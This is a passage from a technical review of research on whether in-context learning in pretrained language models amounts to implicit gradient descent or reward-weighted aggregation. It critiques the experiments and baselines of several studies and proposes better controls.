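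## Pretraining on ordinary text: the dispute over gradient descent

Researchers had a similar dispute about gradient descent before anyone compared pretrained models with REINFORCE. In a comment on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about his group's work, von Oswald wrote that he tried to claim the result only for the simple problems they had studied, and that he was looking for a way to test the idea in pretrained models. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made a claim about pretrained language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They argue that a GPT model with examples in its prompt performs implicit fine-tuning, meaning that the examples affect it in much the same way as further training on them would.

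### From attention to implicit fine-tuning

The argument starts from a linear layer, which multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$. Training the layer by gradient descent on earlier inputs $x'_i$ adds a sum of products to the matrix, each made of an error signal $e_i$ and an input. The trained layer therefore computes

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i\, x_i'^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x'_i \cdot x)$$

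The last sum is linear attention, with the errors as values and the earlier inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues apply the same equation in reverse. Without the softmax and the scaling, a GPT attention head's output for a query $q$ is

$$W_{\text{ZSL}}\, q + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)\,(W_K x'_i \cdot q)$$

Here $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix the head applies when the prompt contains no examples (zero-shot learning), and the $x'_i$ are now the hidden states of the example tokens. The sum over examples has the form of an update to $W_{\text{ZSL}}$, so they call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

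The equation is correct for linear attention, but it reveals little about GPT because it holds for any weights. Take arbitrary values $v_i$ and keys $k_i$, and define the loss $-\sum_i v_i \cdot (W k_i)$. Its gradient with respect to $W$ is $-\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, so one step of length 1 adds exactly the sum in the equation. In this sense, even a network with random weights performs gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction is more informative because its values are the errors of a particular model under a particular loss. The REINFORCE construction is also specific because it requires the product of query and key to equal the score.

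The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues took two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification datasets. They put up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned each model on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices. They then compared the two procedures in four ways:

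| Comparison | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the two sets of attention weights on the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) between the two sets of attention weights on the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

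A "correction" is a question that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning can share many of fine-tuning's corrections because it is accurate overall. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected. Two unrelated methods could overlap that much if the corrected questions were no harder than the rest. The overlap is stronger evidence that the methods are related on SST5, which has five labels, where the figures were 45.0% and 66.7%.

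Fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST2 from 70.5% to 73.9%, while examples in the prompt raised it to 92.7%. If in-context learning were implicitly this kind of fine-tuning, one would expect similar gains.

A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the value is hard to explain as coincidence. But only about 4% of the squared length of one change lies in the direction of the other.

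The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* objects to the choice of baseline. A random change usually makes a model worse, whereas fine-tuning and in-context learning both make it better. Two changes that improve performance might resemble each other more than they resemble noise, even if different mechanisms produce them. The post also points out that Dai and colleagues built several of the common properties they list into the comparison, such as the same training examples in the same order. It notes that the highest cosine similarity for attention weights on any dataset was 0.687. That was for SST2 in the larger model, where the value had been just as high before fine-tuning.

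Gradient descent often works better with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, so Dai and colleagues also tested their theory by adding a decaying sum of earlier values to attention. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take the gain as support for their theory, but they also say that the change strengthens attention's preference for recent tokens. Strengthening that preference was already known to help language models, so it could account for the whole gain.

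### Scores for noise and for untrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reran these comparisons on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to the same length before computing the changes. Suppose the output without examples is a vector $z$, and that the prompt and the fine-tuning each just add random noise, $r$ and $r'$, with $\sqrt{3}$ times the length of $z$. The three vectors are nearly at right angles, so both noisy outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the changes are

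$$\frac{z + r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r - z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\|z\|}$$

The noise terms have nothing in common, but both changes contain $-z$, which gives them a cosine of 0.25. This is higher than either of the original averages. Noise with the same length as $z$ would give about 0.15. The calculation shows that two unrelated changes can produce scores of that size, though not that the original scores came from noise. Without the scaling, the average in the rerun fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

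They also corrected the comparison of attention weights on the question. The original measure compared the weights themselves, which can be similar simply because neither procedure moves them far from where they started, so the new one compares how the weights changed.

Deutch and colleagues then ran both procedures on models that had never learned to predict text. One had entirely random weights, and the other kept only the trained embeddings and normalisation layers. Neither model can learn from a prompt, so a learned algorithm can't explain any similarity between the two procedures in these models. The table gives averages over the five datasets they used for this test.

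| Model | Cosine between changes in attention output | Cosine between changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining either made no difference to the similarity of attention outputs or lowered it, which removes most of the support for implicit fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, but this is less clear for attention weights, where the trained model scored higher on three datasets, about the same on one and slightly lower on one. Pretraining may therefore create some similarity in where the model attends, although a cosine of 0.22 is still low.

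Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to expect a mismatch. When a model reads examples, the change in any layer depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the gradient reaches a layer through all the later layers, so the change depends on them too. They therefore tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer separately, by converting that layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token. This raised the average cosine over all six datasets from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights. They warn that the new method also produces larger gradients, which might explain the improvement.

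Their results are evidence against the claim that in-context learning imitates fine-tuning of the whole transformer, layer by layer. In von Oswald and colleagues' account, gradient descent instead trains a small linear model whose weights exist only implicitly, in the computation on the prompt. Deutch and colleagues note that these two uses of "gradient descent" are incompatible, and that evidence against the first does not rule out the second. The REINFORCE construction is closer to the second because it changes a hidden state and leaves the transformer's parameters unchanged.

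### Arguments from the training data and the weights

Shen and colleagues make six arguments against equating in-context learning with gradient descent in pretrained models. The first, described earlier, is that results from transformers trained only on input-output pairs don't automatically carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

This argument is correct, but it only removes a reason to believe the claim. It isn't direct evidence that language models lack the mechanism, because they might still learn it from ordinary text in another way.

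Shen and colleagues next compared the construction's zeros with the weights of LLaMA-7B. If an input and its answer are each a LLaMA vector with 4,096 entries, a token has 8,192 entries, and a key or query matrix has about 67 million. The regression construction requires all but 4,096 of these to be zero, which is more than 99.99%. It also requires about 75% of the value matrix to be zero. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers counted the entries below various small thresholds. They found a far smaller proportion than the construction requires. The REINFORCE construction would do even worse on this test, since its key matrix would have one non-zero entry among nearly 17 million.

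As explained earlier, changing the axes can remove the zeros without changing the computation. Counting small entries instead of exact zeros doesn't solve the problem. Randomly rotating the axes of the constructed regression matrix would typically give off-diagonal entries of around 0.005 in size, so whether the matrix counted as sparse would depend on the threshold. The measurement shows that LLaMA doesn't contain the constructed matrices as written, but it was never likely to contain them.

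Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could learn the factor $\eta/N$, which becomes infinite when the prompt has no examples. This is a fair objection to the exact linear construction, but softmax attention does not need this factor, as noted earlier.

To test whether in-context learning needs particular weights, they compared checkpoints of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, from between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. The attention matrices kept changing over this period, while accuracy with eight examples in the prompt stayed about the same. They conclude that a family of weights can produce in-context learning, so a proof for one member of the family is not enough.

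The conclusion is correct, but the model could still have used a single mechanism throughout. If training doubled every entry of a head's query matrix and halved every entry of its key matrix, the weights would change a great deal but the attention would stay the same. An average over all the attention weights is also weak evidence about a mechanism that might occupy only a few heads. GPT-J could already learn from its prompt at the first of these checkpoints, so the test cannot show how the ability arose.

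### Order sensitivity

A more serious argument concerns the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning only if the model it produces always gives the same outputs as the original model with the examples in its prompt. Reordering the examples must therefore change both models' outputs by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But the order of examples in a prompt does affect a language model's outputs, so ordinary gradient descent cannot be equivalent to in-context learning.

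They confirmed the difference on LLaMA-7B by presenting eight news-topic examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more with in-context learning than with gradient descent. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

Deutch and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if gradient descent processes the examples one at a time, as it did in the original experiments on implicit fine-tuning. Order then matters because each example affects the gradients for later ones. Shen and colleagues had already tested two optimisers that update on small batches, SGD and Adam, and found in-context learning more sensitive to order than either. But they measured sensitivity every 20 passes over the examples, for up to 200 passes, and found that it declined as training went on. A single pass, which is closer to reading a prompt once, might therefore be more sensitive to order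 than these measurements suggest.

A different reply is that a constructed layer may combine its inputs without regard to order, even though the inputs themselves depend on order. Each example's hidden states can reflect only the examples before it, and the model also encodes the position of each token, so reordering the examples would change the vectors that reach the layer.

The three scored outputs from the earlier sections illustrate this. Suppose an earlier layer adds to each output a tenth of the average of the outputs before it, and the raw linear layer then weights the results by their scores. The update is (0.235, 0.182) if the scores ascend and (0.285, 0.168) if they descend. The final layer is exactly the one in the theorem in both cases, but a test of the whole model would show that order matters.

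Order sensitivity shows that the whole model is not exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent, but the mechanism could still be present somewhere inside it. This defence makes the hypothesis harder to test, because it allows some sensitivity to order and nobody has said how much. One could reduce the ambiguity by preventing the examples from attending to each other and giving them all the same position numbers. If order still affected how strongly the model weighted each example, the weighting itself would depend on order.

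### Comparing outputs on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues finally compared the outputs directly on four datasets, covering news topics (AGNews), sentiment (SST-2) and inference between sentences (CB and RTE). They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples in its prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples for 200 passes at four learning rates. They then compared the two procedures on accuracy, on the overlap between their ten most probable next tokens (six shared tokens would give 0.6), and on the probabilities of the shared tokens.

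In-context learning and gradient descent differed clearly on all three measures. They also overlapped less than two runs of in-context learning with the same examples in different orders. Larger models came no closer to gradient descent than smaller ones, at least between GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA-7B.

Gradient descent also needed more data. Increasing the number of examples from eight to 512 raised its accuracy from 42% to 69% on AGNews and from 49% to 75% on SST-2. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model with examples in its prompt may recognise the task and then use what it learned in pretraining. The forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* makes a similar point about a prompt that lists countries with their capitals. A model that answers "Berlin" for Germany didn't learn this from the capitals of France and England, which only showed it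 what kind of answer to give.

This comparison is the best evidence against the strong form of implicit fine-tuning, but it sets a strict standard. Different gradient descent runs often overlapped little with each other, except early in training. Low overlap with in-context learning therefore shows that the match isn't close, but it is weaker evidence on whether some other form of gradient descent would match better. With one example, some version of gradient descent did match in-context learning's accuracy on each dataset, but the version was different each time and the output probabilities still disagreed.

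The tests of a smaller model inside the transformer are weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction puts the starting weights of the implicit model in the value matrix, and experiments by Akyürek and colleagues pointed to the upper layers. Shen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the value matrix of one randomly chosen layer, from either the last four or the middle of the network. Neither version matched in-context learning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, so a different choice might have matched. They also trained the value matrix to predict the labels as text, whereas the constructed layer reduces the squared error of a linear model, so the failure of their procedure does not imply that the constructed one would fail.

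Much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of experiments comes from their different baselines. Dai and colleagues asked whether in-context learning resembles gradient descent more than chance would predict, while Shen and colleagues asked whether it resembles gradient descent as closely as it resembles itself. Both could be right, since a weak resemblance can be above chance and still far from equivalence. The comparison with untrained models matters more than either baseline, because it shows how much resemblance exists without any learned mechanism.

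All these models are old (GPT-J dates from 2021 and LLaMA-7B from 2023), and the largest has 7 billion parameters. The results may not hold for current models, which were trained on much more data. Kaneko and Baldwin tested newer models in 2026, including Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 32 billion, but they tested for reward-weighted aggregation, not ordinary gradient descent. A negative result about gradient descent also doesn't rule out reward-weighted aggregation, because a model could weight examples by their scores without imitating fine-tuning.

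### What ordinary text could teach about scores

Pretraining can produce such a mechanism only if using scores helps the model predict some of its training text. Many kinds of text contain numerical ratings or rankings, but they don't all train a model to use those numbers in the same way.

News reports contain many passages in which the next word depends on the largest number. If a report gives Smith 4,102 votes and Jones 3,877, the name after "the seat went to" is probably Smith. An attention head that attends more to larger numbers would help predict that name. In a prompt of scored examples, the same head would give more weight to the higher-scoring examples and look like part of a policy-gradient mechanism, although it had only learned to find winners. In a report on a race, the shortest time wins, so a useful head would also have to respond to what the numbers mean. Researchers could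 test whether a model's heads can do this by telling the model that lower scores are better.

Ranked lists are less informative because their order already shows the ranking. On a page that sorts answers by votes, a model can predict that later answers will be worse without reading the vote counts.

Records of repeated attempts are the most similar to the prompts that Kaneko and Baldwin used. An engineer's log might show that a learning rate of 0.1 gave an accuracy of 61%, 0.03 gave 72% and 0.01 gave 78%. The engineer will probably try a lower rate next, such as 0.003. A centred weighting of the attempts would help to predict this, because it moves away from 0.1, towards 0.01 and lower values. An average with only positive weights could never leave the range already tried. But a model could make the same prediction by continuing the downward trend and ignoring the accuracies. Only logs in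 which the latest attempt isn't the best one, for example after a failed experiment, teach a model to use the scores.

Research on a simpler mechanism, the induction head, shows how to test such explanations. When "A" reappears in a text that earlier contained "A B", an induction head makes "B" more likely. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and controlled how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30% of the passages contained repeats. In further experiments, the heads depended on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second.

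Score-tracking heads might likewise need text in which scores are common and reliably predict what follows. The analogy is imperfect, because repeated phrases occur in nearly all text, while scored attempts are probably rare. Using a score also requires reading a number and connecting it to the right passage. But language models are trained on far more text than these small models were, so even a rare kind of document could appear many times.

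### Which training stage deserves the credit

Kaneko and Baldwin write that language models have learned functionally similar mechanisms "through pretraining", but their experiments can't show that pretraining produced them. They examined the internals of the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 4B, and the Think versions of Olmo 3 7B and 32B. All five models are post-trained, and they did not compare any of them with its base model, the version before post-training.

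Post-training could plausibly have contributed. The prompt ends with a request for a higher-scoring output, and instruction training teaches models to follow such requests. Instruction training may also include tasks such as grading answers or revising a draft after feedback, which would make scores useful more often than in ordinary text. In training on rewards, the reward normally changes the weights without appearing in the text the model reads, so this training does not by itself make scores in the text more useful. But a reasoning model trained on rewards may learn to make several attempts at a problem and build on the better ones.

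Comparing each model with its base version would separate some of these possibilities. If the base model already had score-tracking heads, and removing them weakened its response to scores, the mechanism would come mostly from pretraining. If the heads appeared only in the Instruct model, they would come from post-training. The base model might also have heads that track scores, but its outputs might hardly depend on those heads. In that case, post-training would have taught the model to use heads that pretraining had already produced.

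A base model may not follow the request for a better output, so the experimenter could leave the request out and end the prompt with the label that introduces each text. The model would then continue the list. If the examples were in ascending order of score, the model could produce a better text by following the trend, so the order should be random. Both versions of the model should receive the same prompt.

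Saved checkpoints would show when the heads formed. If the heads appeared during pretraining at the same time as the response to scores, that would be stronger evidence of a link than a comparison of finished models. The first checkpoint can come too late, as Aoyama and colleagues found when choosing models for studying induction heads. These heads usually form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training, but the original OLMo's first checkpoint was saved after 4 billion, so they used the Pythia models, which have earlier checkpoints. The OLMo checkpoints might still be early enough for score-tracking heads, which may well form later than induction heads because they have to do more.

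Even a complete series of checkpoints would not show which texts were responsible. To find out, researchers would have to change the training data, as Aoyama and colleagues did with repeated pairs. For example, they could train two models on the same text, but shuffle the ratings, vote counts and test results within each document for one of them. If only the model trained on unshuffled scores learned to weight examples by score, the link between scores and text would be the cause. However, a model small enough to train twice may be too small to make good use of scores.

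## Behavioural evidence: how pretrained models respond to scored examples

Researchers can test how a model responds to scores by changing the prompt and measuring how the output changes. Because these tests don't examine the model's internals, they cannot identify a mechanism, but they can show whether the model behaves in a way that reward-weighted aggregation could explain. Kaneko and Baldwin designed several tests for this purpose. Other groups have studied whether models solve puzzles, choose among gambles or select experiments better when they see the rewards for earlier attempts. Nearly all the models in these studies are post-trained, so the results cannot show which training stage produced the behaviour.

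### Scores and changes in probability

Kaneko and Baldwin sampled eight outputs from a model for the same input, scored them, and put them in the prompt in ascending order of score. They then measured how much this list changed the probability of each output:

$$\Delta \log p(y_i) = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, C) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $C$ is the list of scored examples, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model without the list. If the list makes an output four times as likely, the change is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and these changes on DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The "shuffled" columns show a control in which Kaneko and Baldwin assigned the scores to the examples at random.

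| Model | DROP | DROP, shuffled | GSM8K | GSM8K, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −0.02 |

Higher-scoring examples gained more probability in every model, and the larger model in each family had the higher correlation. Kaneko and Baldwin take the near-zero values in the control as evidence that the scores, rather than the quality of the texts, cause the effect.

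The measure covers only outputs already in the prompt, although the task is to produce a new one. It therefore shows which examples the model becomes most likely to repeat, but not whether its new outputs are better.

It is also unclear what the outputs were. Kaneko and Baldwin describe the task as improving a prompt, but on DROP and GSM8K they measure the probability of the final answer. If each output was an answer to one maths question, exact matching could give it only a score of 0 or 1. A model's most common answer is often right and would appear several times in the list, so a model that ignored the scores and repeated frequent answers would still tend to favour the high-scoring ones.

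### Simpler explanations

A model could show this correlation without computing anything like a policy gradient. It might just favour recent examples, and the list ends with the best one. When Yang and colleagues searched for good instructions, they compared ascending, descending and random orders, and ascending order worked best. They suggest that examples near the end of the prompt affect the model more.

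The model might also copy the best example and ignore the rest. Softmax attention at a low temperature does nearly the same, so copying is partly a special case of the construction, but it would match REINFORCE poorly. If the model ranks the best of eight examples first and the other seven in random order, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.33. It rises to 0.58 if the model ranks the best two correctly and the rest randomly, and to 0.76 if it does so with the best three. All ten correlations for the original scores lie between 0.33 and 0.76. A model that distinguishes only the top two or three examples could produce them, and so could one that distinguishes only the last two or three, because the examples are in ascending order.

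A third possibility is that the model continues a trend, such as towards longer or more specific texts, without using the scores, as with the engineer's log discussed earlier.

The most interesting alternative, raised earlier with product reviews, is that the model predicts what kind of text usually accompanies a high score. Return-conditioned supervised learning trains reinforcement learning agents on this principle (the return is the total reward). *RvS* (2021) puts many such methods into one framework. These methods take recorded behaviour, label each action with the outcome that followed it, and train a network to predict the action from the situation and the outcome. To get good behaviour, the user then specifies a good outcome. The training is ordinary prediction and needs no policy gradient.

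*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to express such a policy as a reweighted version of the recorded behaviour. For outputs $y$ to one fixed input and a requested score $R$, the rule is

$$P(y \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid y)}{P(R)}\, P(y)$$

Suppose a model would write three kinds of opening sentence equally often, and that these get a score of 80 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Requesting a score of 80 then changes their shares from a third each to 60%, 30% and 10%. If $P(R \mid y)$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the output's usual score, these shares equal the weights of the softmax construction. The two mechanisms can therefore produce the same final probabilities, but a return-conditioned model may have learned $P(R \mid y)$ in training and may hardly need the examples.

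*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) applied this idea to prompting. The researchers put the total reward at the start of each example sequence and asked the model for a sequence with a higher reward than any in the prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin make a very similar request in their prompts.

Asking for a middling score would separate the two explanations. In the construction, the query multiplies every score by the same constant, so the attention weights can only increase or only decrease as the score rises. With examples scored 10, 50 and 90, no single head of this kind can give the most weight to the 50. A return-conditioned model asked for a score of 50 would favour texts like the one scored 50. Kaneko and Baldwin always ask for a higher score, a case that fits both explanations equally well.

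### Score and position have the same rank

When examples are listed in ascending order of score and no scores are tied, each example's score has the same rank as its position. A Spearman correlation with score is then also a correlation with position, so a model that gave more weight to later examples regardless of their scores would produce it too.

Whether the shuffled control excludes this depends on how Kaneko and Baldwin ran it. They say they shuffled the score labels "while keeping examples fixed", but not whether they then compared the probability changes with the true scores or the shuffled ones. The table shows the correlation each version would produce in three kinds of model.

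| Version of the control | Model follows the displayed scores | Model favours recent examples | Model favours good texts, ignores scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle scores in the prompt, keep text order, compare with true scores | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| Shuffle scores in the prompt, keep text order, compare with shuffled scores | Positive | Zero | Zero |
| Shuffle scores, re-sort the list by them, compare with true scores | Zero | Zero | Positive |
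| Shuffle scores, re-sort the list by them, compare with shuffled scores | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Leave the prompt alone, shuffle scores only in the calculation | Zero | Zero | Zero |

The control's reported correlation is zero. This fully supports Kaneko and Baldwin's conclusion only if they kept the texts in place and compared the changes with the true scores. If they compared the changes with the shuffled scores that the model saw, the result would be evidence against their conclusion, because a model that followed those scores should still have shown a positive correlation. If they shuffled the scores only when calculating the correlation, the control would have given zero for any model.

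In a separate control on DROP, Kaneko and Baldwin removed the scores from the prompt. The correlation between the true scores and the probability changes fell to 0.06, compared with 0.63 when the prompt gave scores as decimals. They do not state whether the examples were still in ascending order. If they were, the drop is good evidence against a pure preference for recent examples, which would still have produced a correlation without the scores. If the order was random, that preference would also have produced a value near zero.

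When Yang and colleagues hid the scores but kept the ascending order, the search found worse instructions than it did with the scores visible. Their models therefore got something from the scores that the order alone did not provide. But the scores may have helped by showing that the list was improving, which would encourage a model to continue the trend.

Models can also misread the order. In some of Yang and colleagues' tasks, such as finding a short route, lower scores are better. *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports that a language model asked to rephrase the instructions for these tasks often took descending scores to mean descending quality. Stating what the order meant solved the problem.

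Randomising the order of the text–score pairs would remove most of this uncertainty, and the score swap proposed earlier would also separate the scores from text quality.

### Context size, repeated rounds and score formats

Kaneko and Baldwin next varied the number of examples, $N$, from 2 to 32. The average size of the probability changes fell along a $1/N$ curve, while the correlation with the scores stayed about the same. They take this as confirmation of the factor $\eta/N$ in the theorem. But a softmax head that ignored the scores and attended equally to every example would also give each one a weight of $1/N$, so the curve is evidence only for averaging in general.

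It does count against one kind of copying, in which the model repeats a randomly chosen example. Suppose the model does this half the time, and each example is a long text that originally had a probability of one in a billion. Each text's probability rises to 1/4 with two examples and to 1/64 with 32. Going from two examples to 32 therefore reduces the change in log-probability by only 14%, from 19.3 to 16.6, whereas a $1/N$ curve falls by 94%.

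In another experiment, Kaneko and Baldwin repeated the process for ten rounds with eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Scores on four tasks rose quickly at first and then levelled off. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the scores in the prompt matter, because a model that makes more attempts has more chances to succeed. On DROP, however, ten rounds raised the average score by 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with decimal scores in the prompt, but by only 0.02 without scores. This is probably Kaneko and Baldwin's best behavioural evidence that the scores themselves matter, though it doesn't show how the models use them.

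The models also handled scores in several formats. The correlation was 0.63 for decimals, 0.61 for percentages, 0.59 for fractions such as 82/100, 0.58 for points and 0.52 for scores written out in words.

This experiment unintentionally tests the construction. Changing "0.82" to "82 points" multiplies the printed number by 100, so a head that used the number directly would produce a drastically different update, as in the earlier examples of rescaled scores. A rank correlation might not reveal this difference, but the improvement over ten rounds was also nearly the same, at 0.19 for decimals and 0.17 for points. The models therefore seem to convert both formats into a common measure of quality before using them, which the construction doesn't do.

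### Similarity to a REINFORCE step

In the most direct comparison with REINFORCE, Kaneko and Baldwin put eight samples in the prompt with their scores, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same samples with one REINFORCE step. Each procedure gave a list of eight changes in log-probability. Over 100 prompts with five sets of samples each, the cosine similarity between the two lists exceeded 0.45 for every model and task.

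A cosine can be high just because both procedures make the samples more likely on average. If the log-probabilities of four samples change by (2, 0, 2, 0) under one procedure and (2, 2, 0, 0) under the other, the cosine is 0.5 but the correlation is zero. The samples that gained under one procedure were no more likely than the rest to gain under the other. The cosine is positive only because the average increase is 1 in both lists.

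Both procedures could easily cause such an increase, because models tend to repeat text from their prompts, and REINFORCE without a baseline makes every sample with a positive score more likely. Kaneko and Baldwin do not say whether their fine-tuning step subtracted a baseline. Two otherwise unrelated lists would have a cosine of about 0.5 if the average increase in each were as large as the spread around it.

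Subtracting the mean from each list before comparing them would remove this effect. Another useful check would be to compare the prompt with a fine-tuning step that gives all eight samples the same reward. If that step matched equally well, the scores would have contributed nothing to the similarity. The dispute over implicit fine-tuning centred on the same kind of missing baseline, which researchers eventually supplied by testing untrained models.

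The result also depends somewhat on the learning rate. With eight samples, the average cosine was 0.44 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 0.55 at $10^{-5}$. For very small steps, a step ten times as large should change every log-probability ten times as much and leave the cosine the same. Rounding errors in the smaller step might explain the difference, or the larger step might be too large for the changes to be proportional.

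### Improving answers from a reward alone

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether models can improve over many rounds when the only feedback is a number. After each attempt, they added the model's answer and its reward to the prompt. They also added an instruction, which alternated between trying something completely different and aiming for a higher reward. The attempts appeared in the order the model made them, so the best one was not necessarily last.

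One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and graded its own intermediate steps from 0 to 3. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made the attempts independently. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticizes its answers in writing instead of seeing a reward, reached 47%.

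The instruction to try something different could explain part of this gain, because independent attempts often repeat the same mistake. Song and colleagues therefore tested a version with this instruction but no rewards, and it did significantly worse. Performance also fell when they set all the rewards to zero and when they kept only the latest three attempts. Always asking for a higher reward worked about as well as alternating the two instructions.

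These controls make a pure preference for recent text unlikely, since the zero-reward prompts contained the attempts in the same order. But a zero reward marks every attempt as a failure, including the good ones, so the model may have avoided building on them. Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts would have been a cleaner control. The drop with three attempts shows that a longer history helps, which most of the simpler explanations would also predict.

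Song and colleagues also wanted to rule out that the model only searches through what it learned in training. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that the model's version contains. After 200 rounds the model reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.45 for Self-Refine.

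The model clearly used the reward here, but it may not have learned much about the papers. ROUGE-recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a longer abstract with more technical terms will usually score higher. A model could therefore improve its score steadily by making each abstract longer and more technical than the last.

Rewards did not always beat written criticism. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% with rewards and 43.3% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in 30. In its longer reasoning mode, the same model solved more with Self-Refine (83.3%) than with rewards (80%).

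### Choosing among gambles

Bandit problems test more directly whether a model can combine rewards from many attempts. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by having them choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In more than 60% of the 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it.

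Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of prompts and settings, and only one worked well on this problem. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a summary of each button's press count and average reward.

The summary matters because it aggregates the rewards for the model. In 100-round runs without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average so far in 99% of rounds when given the summary, but in only 52% when given the raw list of choices and rewards. Deliberate exploration is an unlikely explanation for the lower figure, because with the raw list the least-used button got under 1% of the presses. GPT-4 could evidently act on averages but did not reliably work them out from the list. Each condition had only ten runs, and current models may well do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

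Bandit tasks could also help to separate raw from centred scores. Suppose a model has won 8 times in 20 presses of one button and 3 times in 5 presses of another. The raw totals, 8 and 3, favour the first button, even though it has won 40% of the time and the second 60%. Subtracting the mean reward over all presses, 0.44, from each reward changes the totals to −0.8 and 0.8, which favours the second button. A model that used raw scores would tend to stay with whichever button it had pressed most. GPT-4's behaviour looks similar, but so does that of a simple algorithm that always picks the button with the best average so far. That algorithm abandoned the best button in 48% of 100-round runs.

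Monea and colleagues had more success with classification tasks, in which the model guesses a label for each new input and is then told whether it was right. On Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, their method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.2% to 72.2%. Models also learned when the labels were meaningless strings such as "label5", though less well unless the prompt began with one correct example for each label. This makes it unlikely that the models relied only on prior knowledge of the labels.

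However, the best results came from prompts that contained only the model's correct guesses. The researchers' program had already discarded the wrong ones, which is equivalent to giving correct guesses a weight of 1 and wrong guesses a weight of 0. The model then had an ordinary few-shot prompt, so it didn't need to weight anything by reward.

The simplest version of the method, which put every guess and its feedback in the prompt, did not learn effectively. A version that put a random selection of past guesses in each prompt did better and kept part of its ability to learn despite the mistakes. Removing or inverting the feedback left almost no improvement in either version, so the feedback mattered. But a centred update would push the model away from a wrong guess, whereas wrong guesses mostly seemed to distract these models. The feedback was also in words, so the experiment doesn't show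 how the models would have handled numerical scores.

### When shuffled feedback makes no difference

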